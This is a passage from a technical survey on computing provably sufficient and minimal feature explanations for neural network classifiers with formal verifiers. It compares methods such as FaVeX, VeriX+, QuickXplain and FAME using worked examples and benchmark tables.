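This limits what parallel hardware can do. Suppose 784 processors each test one pixel of an MNIST image, and 700 of them prove that their pixel can vary alone. The 84 pixels with counterexamples must stay fixed. Only one of the other 700 can be freed based on these results, and the remaining 699 must be checked again with that pixel free. Early in a run, when few features are free, most separate checks are likely to succeed, so most of them would have to be repeated.

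### Storing dead ends

Elsaleh and colleagues built a method that reuses dead ends only where this is sound. They describe a check $q$ by the set $\mathcal X(q)$ of altered inputs it covers and the set $\mathcal Y(q)$ of outputs that would count as a counterexample. A check $q_2$ refines an earlier check $q_1$ if both concern the same network and

$$\mathcal X(q_2)\subseteq\mathcal X(q_1)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal Y(q_2)\subseteq\mathcal Y(q_1).$$

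Every dead end of $q_1$ is then also a dead end of $q_2$, because any counterexample for $q_2$ with that combination of ReLU pieces would also be a counterexample for $q_1$. For explanations, the same outputs count as counterexamples in every check, so the condition only requires that the later check keep fixed every feature the earlier one fixed.

The method stores each dead end as a conflict, a list of ReLU states (on or off) that cannot occur together in a counterexample. Each new check starts by loading the conflicts from all earlier checks that it refines. When the usual bounds fail to settle a case, a logic solver compares the case with the stored conflicts. Suppose one conflict consists of ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 off and ReLU 5 on. If the current case has all three, the verifier can drop it. If the case has the first two and ReLU 5 is undecided, the solver deduces that ReLU 5 must be off,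 which tightens the bounds and saves a split.

This method could not reuse anything in feature-by-feature deletion, because no check refines the previous one. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore used a binary search that frees features in groups. When a group fails or its check times out, the search tries a smaller part of the group. This new check refines the earlier one, so it can reuse its conflicts. When a group succeeds, its features stay free. The next check then covers inputs that the successful one did not, so it cannot reuse that check's conflicts.

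A test of the method used 1,000 traffic-sign images and a convolutional network, and let the free pixels take any value. For 930 images, no failed or timed-out check produced a conflict, so there was nothing to reuse. For the other 70, the method stored about 92 conflicts per image, which led to an average of 2.3 deductions or dropped cases. The average explanation for these 70 images shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features, or about half a percent. Averaged over all 1,000 images, the reduction is 0.3 features.

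These are the sizes at the end of a fixed time budget. The ordinary version was sometimes slightly ahead for about the first 20 seconds, because recording conflicts takes time. After that, the version that stored conflicts tended to reach a given size sooner.

The same method worked better on two other tasks, whose checks nest more often. One, which also used a kind of binary search, was finding the largest ε at which an MNIST decision cannot change. If the check at ε = 0.1 fails and the check at 0.05 succeeds, the next might be at 0.075, which can use the conflicts from 0.1 but not those from 0.05. The other was verifying safety conditions for a spacecraft docking system with only four inputs. When a check timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and checked each half. Each half lies inside the original region, so its check can always use the conflicts from the original one.

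| Task | Conflicts stored per task | Deductions or dropped cases per task | Result without reuse → with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε, MNIST | 107.4 | 8.2 | 315.6 s → 233.5 s (1.35 times as fast) |
| Spacecraft docking | 7.9 | 1.7 | 84.1 s → 43.9 s (1.92 times as fast) |
| Explanations, traffic signs | 92.1 | 2.3 | 848.5 → 844.2 features |

The search for the largest ε also finished on 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. Each deduction took about 40 stored conflicts in the explanation task, 13 in the search for the largest safe ε, and fewer than five in spacecraft docking. The number of deductions is only a rough guide to the time saved. The docking task had the fewest deductions but the largest speed-up, perhaps because dropping one case near the start of a search can avoid thousands of later ones.

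Long conflicts also limit how much work carries over. The method records every split leading to a dead end, including those that didn't contribute to it. A conflict with ten ReLU pieces excludes only one in 1,024 combinations of pieces, and it has no effect until the verifier has chosen at least nine of the same pieces again. Removing the unnecessary splits would make conflicts more useful, but it requires extra analysis of each conflict, which Elsaleh and colleagues leave to future work.

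### Restarting from earlier case splits

De Palma and colleagues' algorithm FaVeX reuses the list of cases from one search in the next, but not the conclusions about them. This is sound for any candidate because a ReLU's input is either negative or not, whichever features are free, so the final cases of one search also cover every altered input in the next. The verifier starts from those cases and calculates new bounds for each, with the newly freed features included.

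In a version of the three-feature example with a weaker third feature, the last term is $-0.2x_3$. Freeing $x_3$ lowers the bound in each of the three stored cases from 0.5 to 0.3. All three bounds are still positive, so the proof is complete after computing three bounds. A search from scratch would compute five, because it would first try the problem without a split and then the case where only the first ReLU is fixed, as on. With the original term $-x_3$, the new bounds would be −0.5, and the verifier would correctly not report a proof.

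A search that always splits a case in two and ends with $L$ final cases also goes through $L-1$ intermediate ones. If the new check needs the same splits, starting from the final cases can therefore avoid computing almost half the bounds. The time saved can be larger on a graphics processor, which can work on many final cases at once instead of reaching them level by level.

If a check ends early with a counterexample or a timeout, FaVeX also stores the cases that are still open, because a list without them wouldn't cover every input. But after a timeout in feature-by-feature deletion, it starts from scratch instead of using the stored cases, since they would probably lead to another timeout.

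De Palma and colleagues took the idea from IVAN, a tool that reuses splits after small changes to a network. According to Elsaleh and colleagues, most earlier work on incremental verification concerned changed networks. Splits remain usable there too because they still cover every input after the weights change, whereas a dead end may disappear.

On a network with 100 ReLUs, reusing splits cut the average time per explanation from 476.6 to 275.5 seconds for traffic signs and from 197.6 to 110.9 seconds for CIFAR-10. The explanations stayed practically the same size. The baseline used the same verifier and the same binary search over groups of features, so the difference comes from reusing the splits.

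The networks with 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs showed no consistent gain, with times changing by less than 1.5% in either direction. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs. With so many to choose from, a split that helped in one check is unlikely to help in the next.

### Searching near the previous result

FaVeX also reuses the altered input that came closest to flipping the decision in the last search for a counterexample. When deletion frees another feature, FaVeX keeps the values from that input and varies only the new feature. If 300 pixels were already free, the search adjusts one value instead of 301.

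In the three-feature example with the term $-x_3$, suppose the search with the first two features free ended at (1, 1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. Raising only $x_3$ to 1 lowers the margin to −0.5, so (1, 1, 1) is a counterexample.

FaVeX first tries a quick ordinary search. If that fails, it runs 128 restricted searches in parallel, some from the ends of the new feature's range and some from random points within it. If any search succeeds, the verifier can skip branch-and-bound. Otherwise it has to continue as usual, because a failed search proves nothing.

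The table shows the average time per image as De Palma and colleagues added each technique to the binary search. A dash means an integer-programming solver replaced the verifier's own splitting, so there were no splits to reuse.

| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset | Binary search only | With reused splits | With restricted search as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 65.2 s | – | 26.0 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 345.5 s | – | 56.3 s |
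| 100 | MNIST | 146.5 s | – | 58.3 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 476.6 s | 275.5 s | 55.4 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 197.6 s | 110.9 s | 25.1 s |
| 25,000 | MNIST | 1,027 s | 1,041 s | 728 s |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1,367 s | 1,374 s | 1,334 s |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 9,165 s | 9,116 s | 5,407 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8,284 s | 8,231 s | 8,305 s |

The restricted search saved much more time than reusing splits. On the 100-ReLU network, it sped up the computation by a further factor of four to five. About 287 checks per traffic sign on that network ended in a counterexample or a timeout, so finding counterexamples quickly speeds up a large share of the run.

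The results for the two large networks concern verifier-optimal explanations, the weaker kind that lets undecided features vary. On MNIST, the restricted search also found more counterexamples, 196 per image instead of 151 on the largest network. On CIFAR-10 the number hardly changed, which suggests the ordinary search was already finding nearly all the reachable counterexamples.

### How much to store

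Storing more cases can slow a verifier down. The verifier must compute at least one new bound for every stored case, even if the next check could succeed without any splits. If the next check needs a split that the stored list lacks, the verifier may have to repeat that split in hundreds of cases.

FaVeX therefore has a cap. If a check leaves more cases than the cap allows, the next one starts from scratch. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect on the complete algorithm:

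| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset | Cap of 25 cases | Cap of 500 cases | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Traffic signs | 41.0 s | 29.4 s | 30.5 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 14.4 s | 13.9 s | 13.9 s |
| 25,000 | MNIST | 613 s | 629 s | 786 s |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1,140 s | 1,151 s | 1,205 s |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 4,447 s | 4,890 s | 4,659 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 6,543 s | 6,533 s | 6,759 s |

For traffic signs on the small network, a cap of 25 made the run 39% slower than a cap of 500. For MNIST on the 25,000-ReLU network, removing the cap made the run 28% slower than a cap of 25. Most other differences were small.

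Storing counterexamples involves a similar trade-off in the search for a smallest explanation. All the flipping sets stay valid within one search, because the input and the perturbation domain don't change, but they may not stay valid in a new search. Gamba and colleagues found this when explaining logic puzzles step by step, where each step starts a new search with one or more additional known facts. A group of clues and facts that can all be true together stays consistent in every later step, much as a counterexample remains an input with a different decision. But an explanation must intersect the complements of those groups, which have to be recomputed for each step. In a small worked example, reusing the groups reduced the second step from five rounds to two.

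The corresponding rule for a classifier is to store the altered input itself and recompute the flipping set for each new input. In the three-feature OR example, the stored point (0,0,1) gives the flipping set {1,2} for the input (1,1,1). The input (1,1,0) also has the decision 1, but it differs from the stored point in all three features, so the flipping set becomes {1,2,3}. This set is valid but not minimal, since changing feature 1 alone flips the decision. The stored point must also lie in the new input's perturbation domain. If pixels can change by only a few percent, a counterexample for one photograph will almost never qualify for another.

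Reuse can take more time than it saves, even when it is valid. In tests on ten puzzles, Gamba and colleagues found that storing the consistent groups and loading them into a new solver for each search increased the total time. The fastest method kept a separate solver running for each fact that still needed an explanation, which avoided reloading the groups.

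## Reducing the number and size of checks while keeping minimality

Reusing results from one check to the next saves little time on large networks. Researchers have also tried to make fewer checks, or to run each check on a smaller network. The methods below still produce a subset-minimal explanation, as long as the verifier resolves every check.

### Freeing features in blocks

Deletion makes one check per feature. Binary search tries to free many features at once:

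1. Start with one block that contains all the features in traversal order.
2. Ask the verifier whether the whole block can vary together with the features that are already free. If it can, free the block for good.
3. If it can't, split the block in half and test the first half, then the second, in the same way.
4. If a block with only one feature fails, fix that feature for good.

Binary search returns the same explanation as deletion if both traverse the features in the same order, because a block passes its check exactly when it contains no feature that deletion would keep. If the block contains no such feature, deletion would free its features one by one, and the proof for the last one covers the whole block. If it contains one, the counterexample that made deletion keep that feature also makes the block's check fail, since every feature the counterexample changes is free in that check.

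The number of checks therefore depends only on how many features the explanation has and where they stand in the order. Each failed block of two or more features leads to two more checks. For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the totals are:

| Pixels in the explanation | All at the end of the order | Spread evenly over the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 16 | 43 | 223 |
| 128 | 261 | 1,023 |
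| 512 | 1,025 | 2,047 |
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2,047 |

Deletion takes 1,024 checks in every row. Binary search needs far fewer when the explanation is small, but if the explanation's pixels are evenly spread, it loses this advantage once they cover an eighth of the image. When it has to split nearly every block, binary search takes almost twice as many checks as deletion.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that avoids some of these checks, used in VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. It never tests the whole image as one block, and when the first half of a block fails, it splits the second half without testing it as a whole. This lowers the worst case for 1,024 pixels to 1,535 checks, which is still about 50% more than deletion needs.

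De Palma and colleagues compared binary search with one-by-one deletion, using the same verifier for both. The fourth column below shows deletion, and the fifth shows binary search. The sixth adds the reuse of splits and the restricted counterexample search from the previous section. The last shows the complete FaVeX algorithm, which also switches between binary search and deletion.

| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset | Pixels in the explanation | One by one | Binary search | With reuse | FaVeX |
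|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 71 of 784 | 183 s | 65 s | 26 s | 21 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 204 of 1,024 | 468 s | 198 s | 25 s | 14 s |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 462 of 1,024 | 1,288 s | 1,367 s | 1,334 s | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 457 of 784 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 5,407 s | 4,447 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 733 of 1,024 | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 8,305 s | 6,533 s |

Binary search more than halved the time on the small networks in the table, but it was slower than deletion on the largest network. De Palma and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the explanations, which forces the search to split most blocks into small pieces. The last three rows are for verifier-optimal explanations, the weaker kind that lets undecided features vary. On the networks in these rows, a block can also fail because its check timed out, which causes further splits. The two rows for the largest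 network average only three images each.

FaVeX limits the time lost on failed block checks by giving every block check only a tenth of the normal time limit. It also switches to testing all the remaining features one by one as soon as the check of a single feature fails or times out. FaVeX tests the features that seem least important first, so few long runs of unnecessary features probably remain after the first failure.

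If FaVeX works through the blocks in traversal order, it needs at most 1,034 checks for 1,024 pixels, only ten more than deletion. It reaches that maximum when the first pixel fails, because it uses 11 checks to find that pixel and 1,023 for the rest. If that pixel were the only necessary one, plain binary search would have finished in 21 checks. The switch therefore uses more checks in some of the best cases to avoid the worst ones. In the experiments, the switch was the only part of FaVeX that consistently saved time on both large networks, but for CIFAR-10 images on the largest network, the complete algorithm was only 5% faster than one-by-one deletion.

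### Finding a better order

Checking features in a good order makes the explanation smaller and groups the unnecessary features together, which suits binary search. VeriX scores each pixel's influence by setting the pixel to black or inverting its brightness, which ignores ε, the largest permitted change. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and ε is 0.05, its lowest permitted value is 0.85, but VeriX scores it at 0 or 0.1.

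VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time vary within ε and calculates a lower bound on the original class's score. The pixels with the highest bounds come first, because varying them seems to lower the score the least. FaVeX uses a lower bound on the margin between the original class's score and the others, because the decision also depends on how far the other scores can rise. Both rankings need one bound per pixel, and a graphics processor can calculate many of these in parallel.

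De Palma and colleagues ran FaVeX with each order. The table shows the average number of pixels in the explanation. The last two columns are for orders based on the margin, which is calculated with simple intervals in one and a tighter linear relaxation in the other.

| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | Margin, intervals | Margin, tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 91 | 72 | 71 | 80 |
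| 20 | Traffic signs | 737 | 357 | 356 | 352 |
| 100 | MNIST | 94 | 77 | 83 | 102 |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 311 | 223 | 221 | 204 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 547 | 429 | 457 | 552 |

Taking ε into account helped a great deal, especially on traffic signs. The differences among the other three orders were smaller and inconsistent. On MNIST, the tighter bounds gave larger explanations than the simple intervals, so scoring each pixel more accurately doesn't necessarily give a better order.

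Suppose three features all start at 0, each can rise to 1, and the margin is

$$1-2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)-2\max(0,\,x_1+x_3-1)-0.2x_2-0.2x_3.$$

The margin stays at 1 if only feature 1 varies, but it can fall to 0.8 if only feature 2 or only feature 3 varies. Feature 1 therefore looks least important, and deletion frees it first. Freeing either feature 2 or feature 3 as well would let the margin fall to −1.2, so both must stay fixed. But if feature 1 is fixed instead, features 2 and 3 can safely vary together, with a margin of at least 0.6. Although the scores are exact, following them leads to an explanation with two features when one is enough.

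This is the circularity that Boumazouza and colleagues object to, but it affects only the size of the result. The explanation is still subset-minimal.

### Changing the order during the search

QuickXplain, an algorithm that Junker published in 2004 for conflicting constraints, can recover from a bad order. VeriX+ uses this version:

1. Split the block in half and test the first half. If it passes, free it and continue with the second half.
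2. If it fails, test the second half. If that passes, free it and continue with the first half.
3. If both fail, work through the first half and then the second in the same way. If a half contains only one feature, fix it.

In the example above with the order 1, 2, 3, the first block is {1,2} and the second is {3}. The first block fails its check and the second passes, so feature 3 becomes free. Feature 1 then fails and feature 2 passes, so feature 2 also becomes free. Feature 1 fails again and stays fixed as the only feature in the explanation. Binary search with the same order would have returned {2,3}.

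For 1,024 pixels, QuickXplain needs 11 checks if all the pixels can vary together and 2,046 if every pixel is necessary. Wu and colleagues call needing 2,046 checks the worst case, but their algorithm needs 2,558 if only every second pixel is necessary. In each pair, it tests the necessary pixel, frees the other one, and then tests the necessary pixel again.

The table shows average explanation sizes and times from their experiments on three convolutional networks, each with about 20 ReLUs.

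| Order and search | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX order, one by one | 105.7 pixels, 439 s | 569.0 pixels, 1,898 s | 664.8 pixels, 1,617 s |
| VeriX order, binary search | 105.7 pixels, 46 s | 569.0 pixels, 394 s | 664.8 pixels, 448 s |
| VeriX order, QuickXplain | 105.7 pixels, 52 s | 506.0 pixels, 466 s | 652.9 pixels, 568 s |
| VeriX+ order, binary search | 100.8 pixels, 42 s | 355.8 pixels, 251 s | 553.5 pixels, 371 s |
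| VeriX+ order, QuickXplain | 100.6 pixels, 47 s | 355.3 pixels, 330 s | 552.8 pixels, 482 s |

On traffic signs, QuickXplain removed 63 pixels from the explanations with the VeriX order, but only half a pixel with the better VeriX+ order. It was slower than binary search in every case, so with a good order it takes extra time and barely shrinks the explanations.

VeriX+ saves some of the time by ordering the comparisons within each check. Its verifier compares the original class with each of the other nine separately, starting with the class that has the second-highest score, because a counterexample is most likely there. If it finds one, it can skip the rest. A successful check takes no less time, because proving sufficiency still requires all nine comparisons. For traffic signs, this ordering alone cut the time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

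Binary search then cut the time to 394 seconds, although more than half of the pixels were in the explanation. With an explanation that large, binary search can't need many fewer checks than deletion, and it may need more. It probably saved time because one successful check of a block replaced many successful checks that each needed nine comparisons. But on a large network, many failed checks run for a long time without finding a counterexample, so the extra failed checks in binary search add a lot of time.

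The details of the search also affect the number of checks. An earlier form of binary search restarts from the beginning of the order after every feature it keeps. In the VeriX+ comparison, it needed 5,219 checks per image on the CIFAR-10 network, while QuickXplain needed 985 with the better order.

### How far the result is from the smallest explanation

On MNIST, the VeriX+ order shortened the average explanation by only about five pixels. In the 2024 version of the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues speculate that the original explanations were already close to the smallest size. Proving this requires a lower bound on explanation size, because two orders could give similar sizes that are both far from the smallest.

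The size of any sufficient explanation is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. Flipping sets can give a lower bound, since every explanation must contain at least one feature from each of them. If there are five flipping sets and no two of them share a feature, every explanation has at least five features. In 2023, Bassan and Katz used a neural network verifier to compute both bounds.

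The simplest lower bound counts the features that can each flip the decision alone, which takes 784 checks for an MNIST image. The next step is to look for pairs that can flip it together, and the image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Each check is relatively easy because only two features vary, but at a tenth of a second each, checking every pair would take more than eight hours.

If every minimal set of features that can flip the decision has at most two members, checking single features and pairs is enough to find a sufficient explanation at most twice the smallest possible size. The method collects flipping pairs that share no features until every remaining flipping pair overlaps a collected one. It then fixes both features of each collected pair, along with every feature that can flip the decision alone. Any sufficient explanation must contain all of those single features and at least one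 feature from each collected pair, which gives the factor of two.

If the minimal flipping sets are larger, the bound can be very weak. In the majority vote over 21 features, every flipping set has at least 11 features, so any two of them overlap. Counting disjoint flipping sets therefore gives a lower bound of one, although the smallest explanation has 11 features. The bound may also be weak for images when ε is small and many pixels must change before the decision flips.

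Bassan and Katz also worked with fixed blocks of features, which reduce the number of checks differently from binary search. If we divide an MNIST image into 49 squares of 4 × 4 pixels and treat each square as one feature, deletion takes 49 checks. The result is subset-minimal among sets of squares, but the kept squares may contain unnecessary pixels. Deletion can then continue pixel by pixel inside those squares to make the result minimal among sets of pixels. If five squares remain, this takes another 80 checks, for a total of 129. If all 49 remain, the total is 833, compared with 784 for deleting pixels one by one from the start.

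### Checking a smaller network first

Even when there are few checks, each one can take a long time on a large network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues therefore run most checks on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike within the perturbation domain. For example, if five neurons always output values between 0.98 and 1, one neuron can represent all five as long as the calculation allows for their small differences.

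The reduced network returns a range for each class's score, and the original network's score always lies inside that range. A candidate explanation passes if the range for the originally predicted class stays above the ranges for all other classes, whatever values the free features take. The original network must then predict the same class, so a sufficient explanation for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original.

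Minimality does not carry over in this way, because merging widens the ranges. Even if the widened ranges overlap, the original scores may still be far apart. The three-feature network that chose class 2 in the earlier interval-bounds example illustrates this, with the merging step simplified.

| Network | Fixed features | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
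| Three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| Three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | not proved |
| Two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

On the smallest network, the proof requires features 2 and 3. After the algorithm separates one of the three merged neurons, feature 3 alone is enough. The set {2,3} is therefore sufficient for the original network but not minimal.

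The algorithm handles this separately for each feature it tries to free:

1. Build a reduced network for the candidate and check it. If it passes, free the feature.
2. If it fails, take an altered input from the failed check and run it on the original network. If the decision changes there, the counterexample is genuine and the feature stays fixed.
3. If the decision doesn't change, separate some of the merged neurons and check again. If necessary, continue until the network is back to its original size.

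If every check gets an answer, the algorithm produces the same result as deletion that processes the features in the same order. It can make many more checks than deletion because one feature may need several, so it saves time only if enough checks succeed on small networks. Later checks are harder because more features are free, so the algorithm starts checking each new feature at the network size that last worked.

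Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. The table gives the average time for a full run and the average explanation size under a fixed time limit.

| Dataset | Time, original network | Time, reduced networks | Time limit | Size, original network | Size, reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
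| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

The method cut the time of a full run by 36 to 56%. Its explanations in the last column are smaller because it got further within the time limit, and both methods would reach the same result if they ran to the end. If the algorithm stops early, the explanation it returns is sufficient but not necessarily minimal. Explanation sizes varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 129 pixels for MNIST and more than 230 for the other two datasets.

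Adjusting the network size during a run also produced smaller explanations than any fixed size tested. Within the MNIST time limit, explanations averaged 204 pixels when the algorithm adjusted the size, compared with 286 pixels at the best fixed size, which kept 50% of the neurons. Keeping only 10% gave an average of 507 pixels because so many checks failed, while keeping 90% gave 373 because each check took too long.

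### Using a model that is easier to explain

Reduced networks leave the model itself unchanged. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* takes a different approach and studies models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. With two classes, the decision is 1 if

$$\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)\ge 0.$$

Suppose the decision is 1, and let $d_i$ be the most that feature $i$ can lower its own term within the perturbation domain. If the features vary independently, the most that a set of free features can lower the sum is the total of their $d_i$. A candidate is therefore sufficient exactly when this total is no more than the original sum. Freeing the features with the smallest $d_i$ first frees as many as possible.

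The three-feature example $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) fits this form, because it returns 1 exactly when $2x_1+x_2+x_3-2\ge 0$. At (1,1,1) the left side is 2, and the $d_i$ are 2, 1 and 1. Freeing features 2 and 3 can lower the left side only to 0, so the smallest explanation is {1}. Freeing feature 1 first could also lower it to 0, which would leave the larger explanation {2,3}. In an additive model, scores for single features are enough to avoid that mistake, because the joint effect of features is the sum of their separate effects.

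Bassan and colleagues compute the explanation in two stages. The first ranks the features by $d_i$. Finding the exact minimum of each small network can take a lot of computation, so a verifier instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on it and repeatedly halves the gap. It can stop when the ranges for different features no longer overlap, since the order is then certain. Near-ties take the longest to separate, and exact ties would never separate, but the order of tied features doesn't affect the size of the explanation.

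The second stage uses binary search to find how many of the highest-ranked features must stay fixed, which takes about ten checks for 784 features. Here a failed check rules out all smaller numbers, whereas in a general network a failed block must still be split and tested further.

Only the checks on the complete model are logarithmic in number, and the first stage still has to analyse every feature. At ten halvings per feature, 784 features would need 7,840 calls to the verifier. But each call concerns a small network with a single input, and the calls for different features can run in parallel. In the paper's experiments, the method produced smaller explanations than algorithms that aim only for subset-minimal ones, and took much less time.

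The proofs are useful even though additive models are usually considered easy to interpret. People normally read these models by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled values, and such plots can miss a narrow dip. Bassan and colleagues give an example from a credit dataset in which one feature seems to guarantee a positive decision, but small changes in either of two other features can reverse it.

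The restriction rules out interactions between features. For example, an additive model can't return 1 exactly when two binary features are equal. It would need a sum of at least 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and a negative sum for (0,1) and (1,0). But both pairs of sums have the same total, $2\beta_0+f_1(0)+f_1(1)+f_2(0)+f_2(1)$, which can't be both negative and at least 0. Image recognition relies heavily on such interactions, since a dark pixel means little without its neighbours. The method also can't explain a network that is already in use. Someone would have to train an additive model to replace it, and the explanations would be of the new model's decisions.

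## Weaker guarantees in exchange for runtime

To prove that an explanation is subset-minimal, a verifier has to complete every check, which it often can't do on networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs. Several methods therefore offer weaker guarantees. Most still prove that the explanation is sufficient, but a few prove nothing about the original network.

### Covering fewer inputs or fewer wrong decisions

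The simplest way to speed up a check is to reduce ε. The free features then vary less and more ReLUs stay stable, but the proof covers only a small neighbourhood of the input. On MNIST, Boumazouza and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so a black pixel can become at most 5% grey and the proof doesn't cover an extra pen stroke. For traffic signs they used 0.01.

A set that is sufficient at one ε is also sufficient at every smaller ε, because the smaller domain lies inside the larger one. The smallest explanation can therefore only grow as ε increases. Suppose the margin is 1 and each of ten features can lower it by up to ε:

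| ε | Features that can vary together | Features that must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 9 |

Every row uses the same model and input, so the size of an explanation means little without its ε. A larger ε loosens the bounds, so the verifier can free fewer features and explanations get larger. Boumazouza and colleagues also say that a larger ε loosens the bounds, but they conclude that size is "inversely related" to ε. They kept one ε per dataset, so their experiments don't test how size changes with ε.

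Deletion doesn't always find the smallest explanation, so its results can shrink as ε grows. Take three features that start at 0 and can rise to ε, with the margin

$$1-0.9x_1-0.3x_2-0.3x_3.$$

At ε = 1, deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 frees feature 1 because the margin stays at least 0.1. Features 2 and 3 must then stay fixed. At ε = 1.2, feature 1 alone can push the margin to −0.08, so it stays fixed and the other two become free, which gives a smaller explanation than at ε = 1.

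A proof can also rule out fewer wrong decisions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a network recognizes a stop sign. The class it is closest to choosing instead is "No Passing", but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. Their method, ViTaX, proves that no change of up to ε in the pixels it allows to vary raises the 60 km/h score above the stop score.

The paper describes this as a guarantee that the original classification persists. That claim is too strong because the condition compares only two scores, so the network could still switch to "No Passing". An optional condition in the paper would rule that out, but the evaluation doesn't use it.

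### Stopping early

Deletion can stop at any time and still return a sufficient explanation. The last successful check covers all the features that are free at that point, and the untested ones stay fixed. In the example $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), a run in the order 3, 2, 1 that stops after one check returns {1,2}, which is sufficient but includes feature 2 unnecessarily.

The search method affects how useful an early result is. After 100 checks, one-by-one deletion has freed at most 100 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. Binary search can free half the image with its second check if that half is irrelevant.

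An interrupted run also proves that each feature it kept because of a counterexample belongs to every sufficient explanation inside the returned set. This is because the counterexample changes only that feature and features that are already free. In the breast cancer example, the run returned {6,7,9} with a counterexample for feature 6 and timeouts for features 7 and 9, so any smaller explanation inside this set must contain feature 6.

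### Letting undecided features vary

On large networks, nearly all the kept features can be undecided. De Palma and colleagues therefore changed what happens after a timeout. Their verifier-optimal explanations sort the features into three groups:

- Invariant features: the verifier has proved that they can all vary together.
- Features with a counterexample: the verifier found one when the feature varied along with the invariant and unknown features.
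- Unknown features: the verifier reached no answer.

The explanation consists of the last two groups. Unlike in a standard run, a feature whose check times out stays free during all later checks. The breast cancer example shows the difference:

| Feature | Standard run | Verifier-optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | can vary | can vary |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, fixed again | timeout, stays free |
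| 8 | can vary | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, fixed again | counterexample |
| Explanation | {6,7,9} | {6,7,8,9} |

Both explanations are sufficient. De Palma and colleagues regard features with a counterexample as more important, but such a feature may be unnecessary. Feature 8 has a counterexample, yet the standard run proved that {6,7,9} is sufficient without it. The counterexample depends on feature 7 also varying, but the final explanation keeps feature 7 fixed.

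If all the unknown features can vary together with the invariant ones, the features with a counterexample form a subset-minimal explanation by themselves. Otherwise, they aren't sufficient, and the run doesn't show which unknown features to add.

On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the change produced counterexamples where the standard method had found none. The figures are rounded averages over three images per dataset.

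| Dataset | Explanation | Pixels with a counterexample | Unknown pixels | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | standard | 0 | 452 | 452 | 14,318 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | verifier-optimal | 207 | 249 | 457 | 4,447 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | standard | 0 | 731 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | verifier-optimal | 467 | 266 | 733 | 6,533 s |

The runs were three to four times as fast because the domain keeps growing after a timeout, so more checks end early with a counterexample.

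Surprisingly, the explanations grew by only a few pixels. After the first timeout, a verifier-optimal run can hardly free any more pixels, because each further proof would also have to cover the undecided one. The standard run doesn't have this restriction, yet it freed only about five more pixels on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. It apparently spent hours on checks that freed almost nothing, and stopping at the first timeout would have left only slightly fewer pixels free.

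The split between the two groups also depends on the search, so a pixel can move from one group to the other even when the network and the image stay the same. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues tried an order based on simple interval bounds. The total stayed almost the same, at 729 pixels, but the number with a counterexample rose from 467 to 513. On MNIST, raising the cap on stored branch-and-bound cases from 25 to 500 lowered the number with a counterexample from 207 to 186.

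### FAME and minimality relative to a linear bound

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids branch-and-bound in its main phase. It uses a linear relaxation to free many features at once. Let $c$ be the original class and $i$ a wrong one. The relaxation gives a bound of the form

$$f_i(x')-f_c(x')\;\le\;-B_i+\sum_{j\ \text{free}}c_{ij}.$$

Here $B_i$ is how far the bound lies below zero at the original input, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that feature $j$ can raise the bound. If the values of $c_{ij}$ for the free features add up to no more than $B_i$ for every wrong class $i$, no wrong class can overtake the original one. This is true even if the features interact inside the network, because the bound holds when they all vary together.

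In the paper's example, the budgets are 10 for class 1 and 20 for class 2:

| Feature | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

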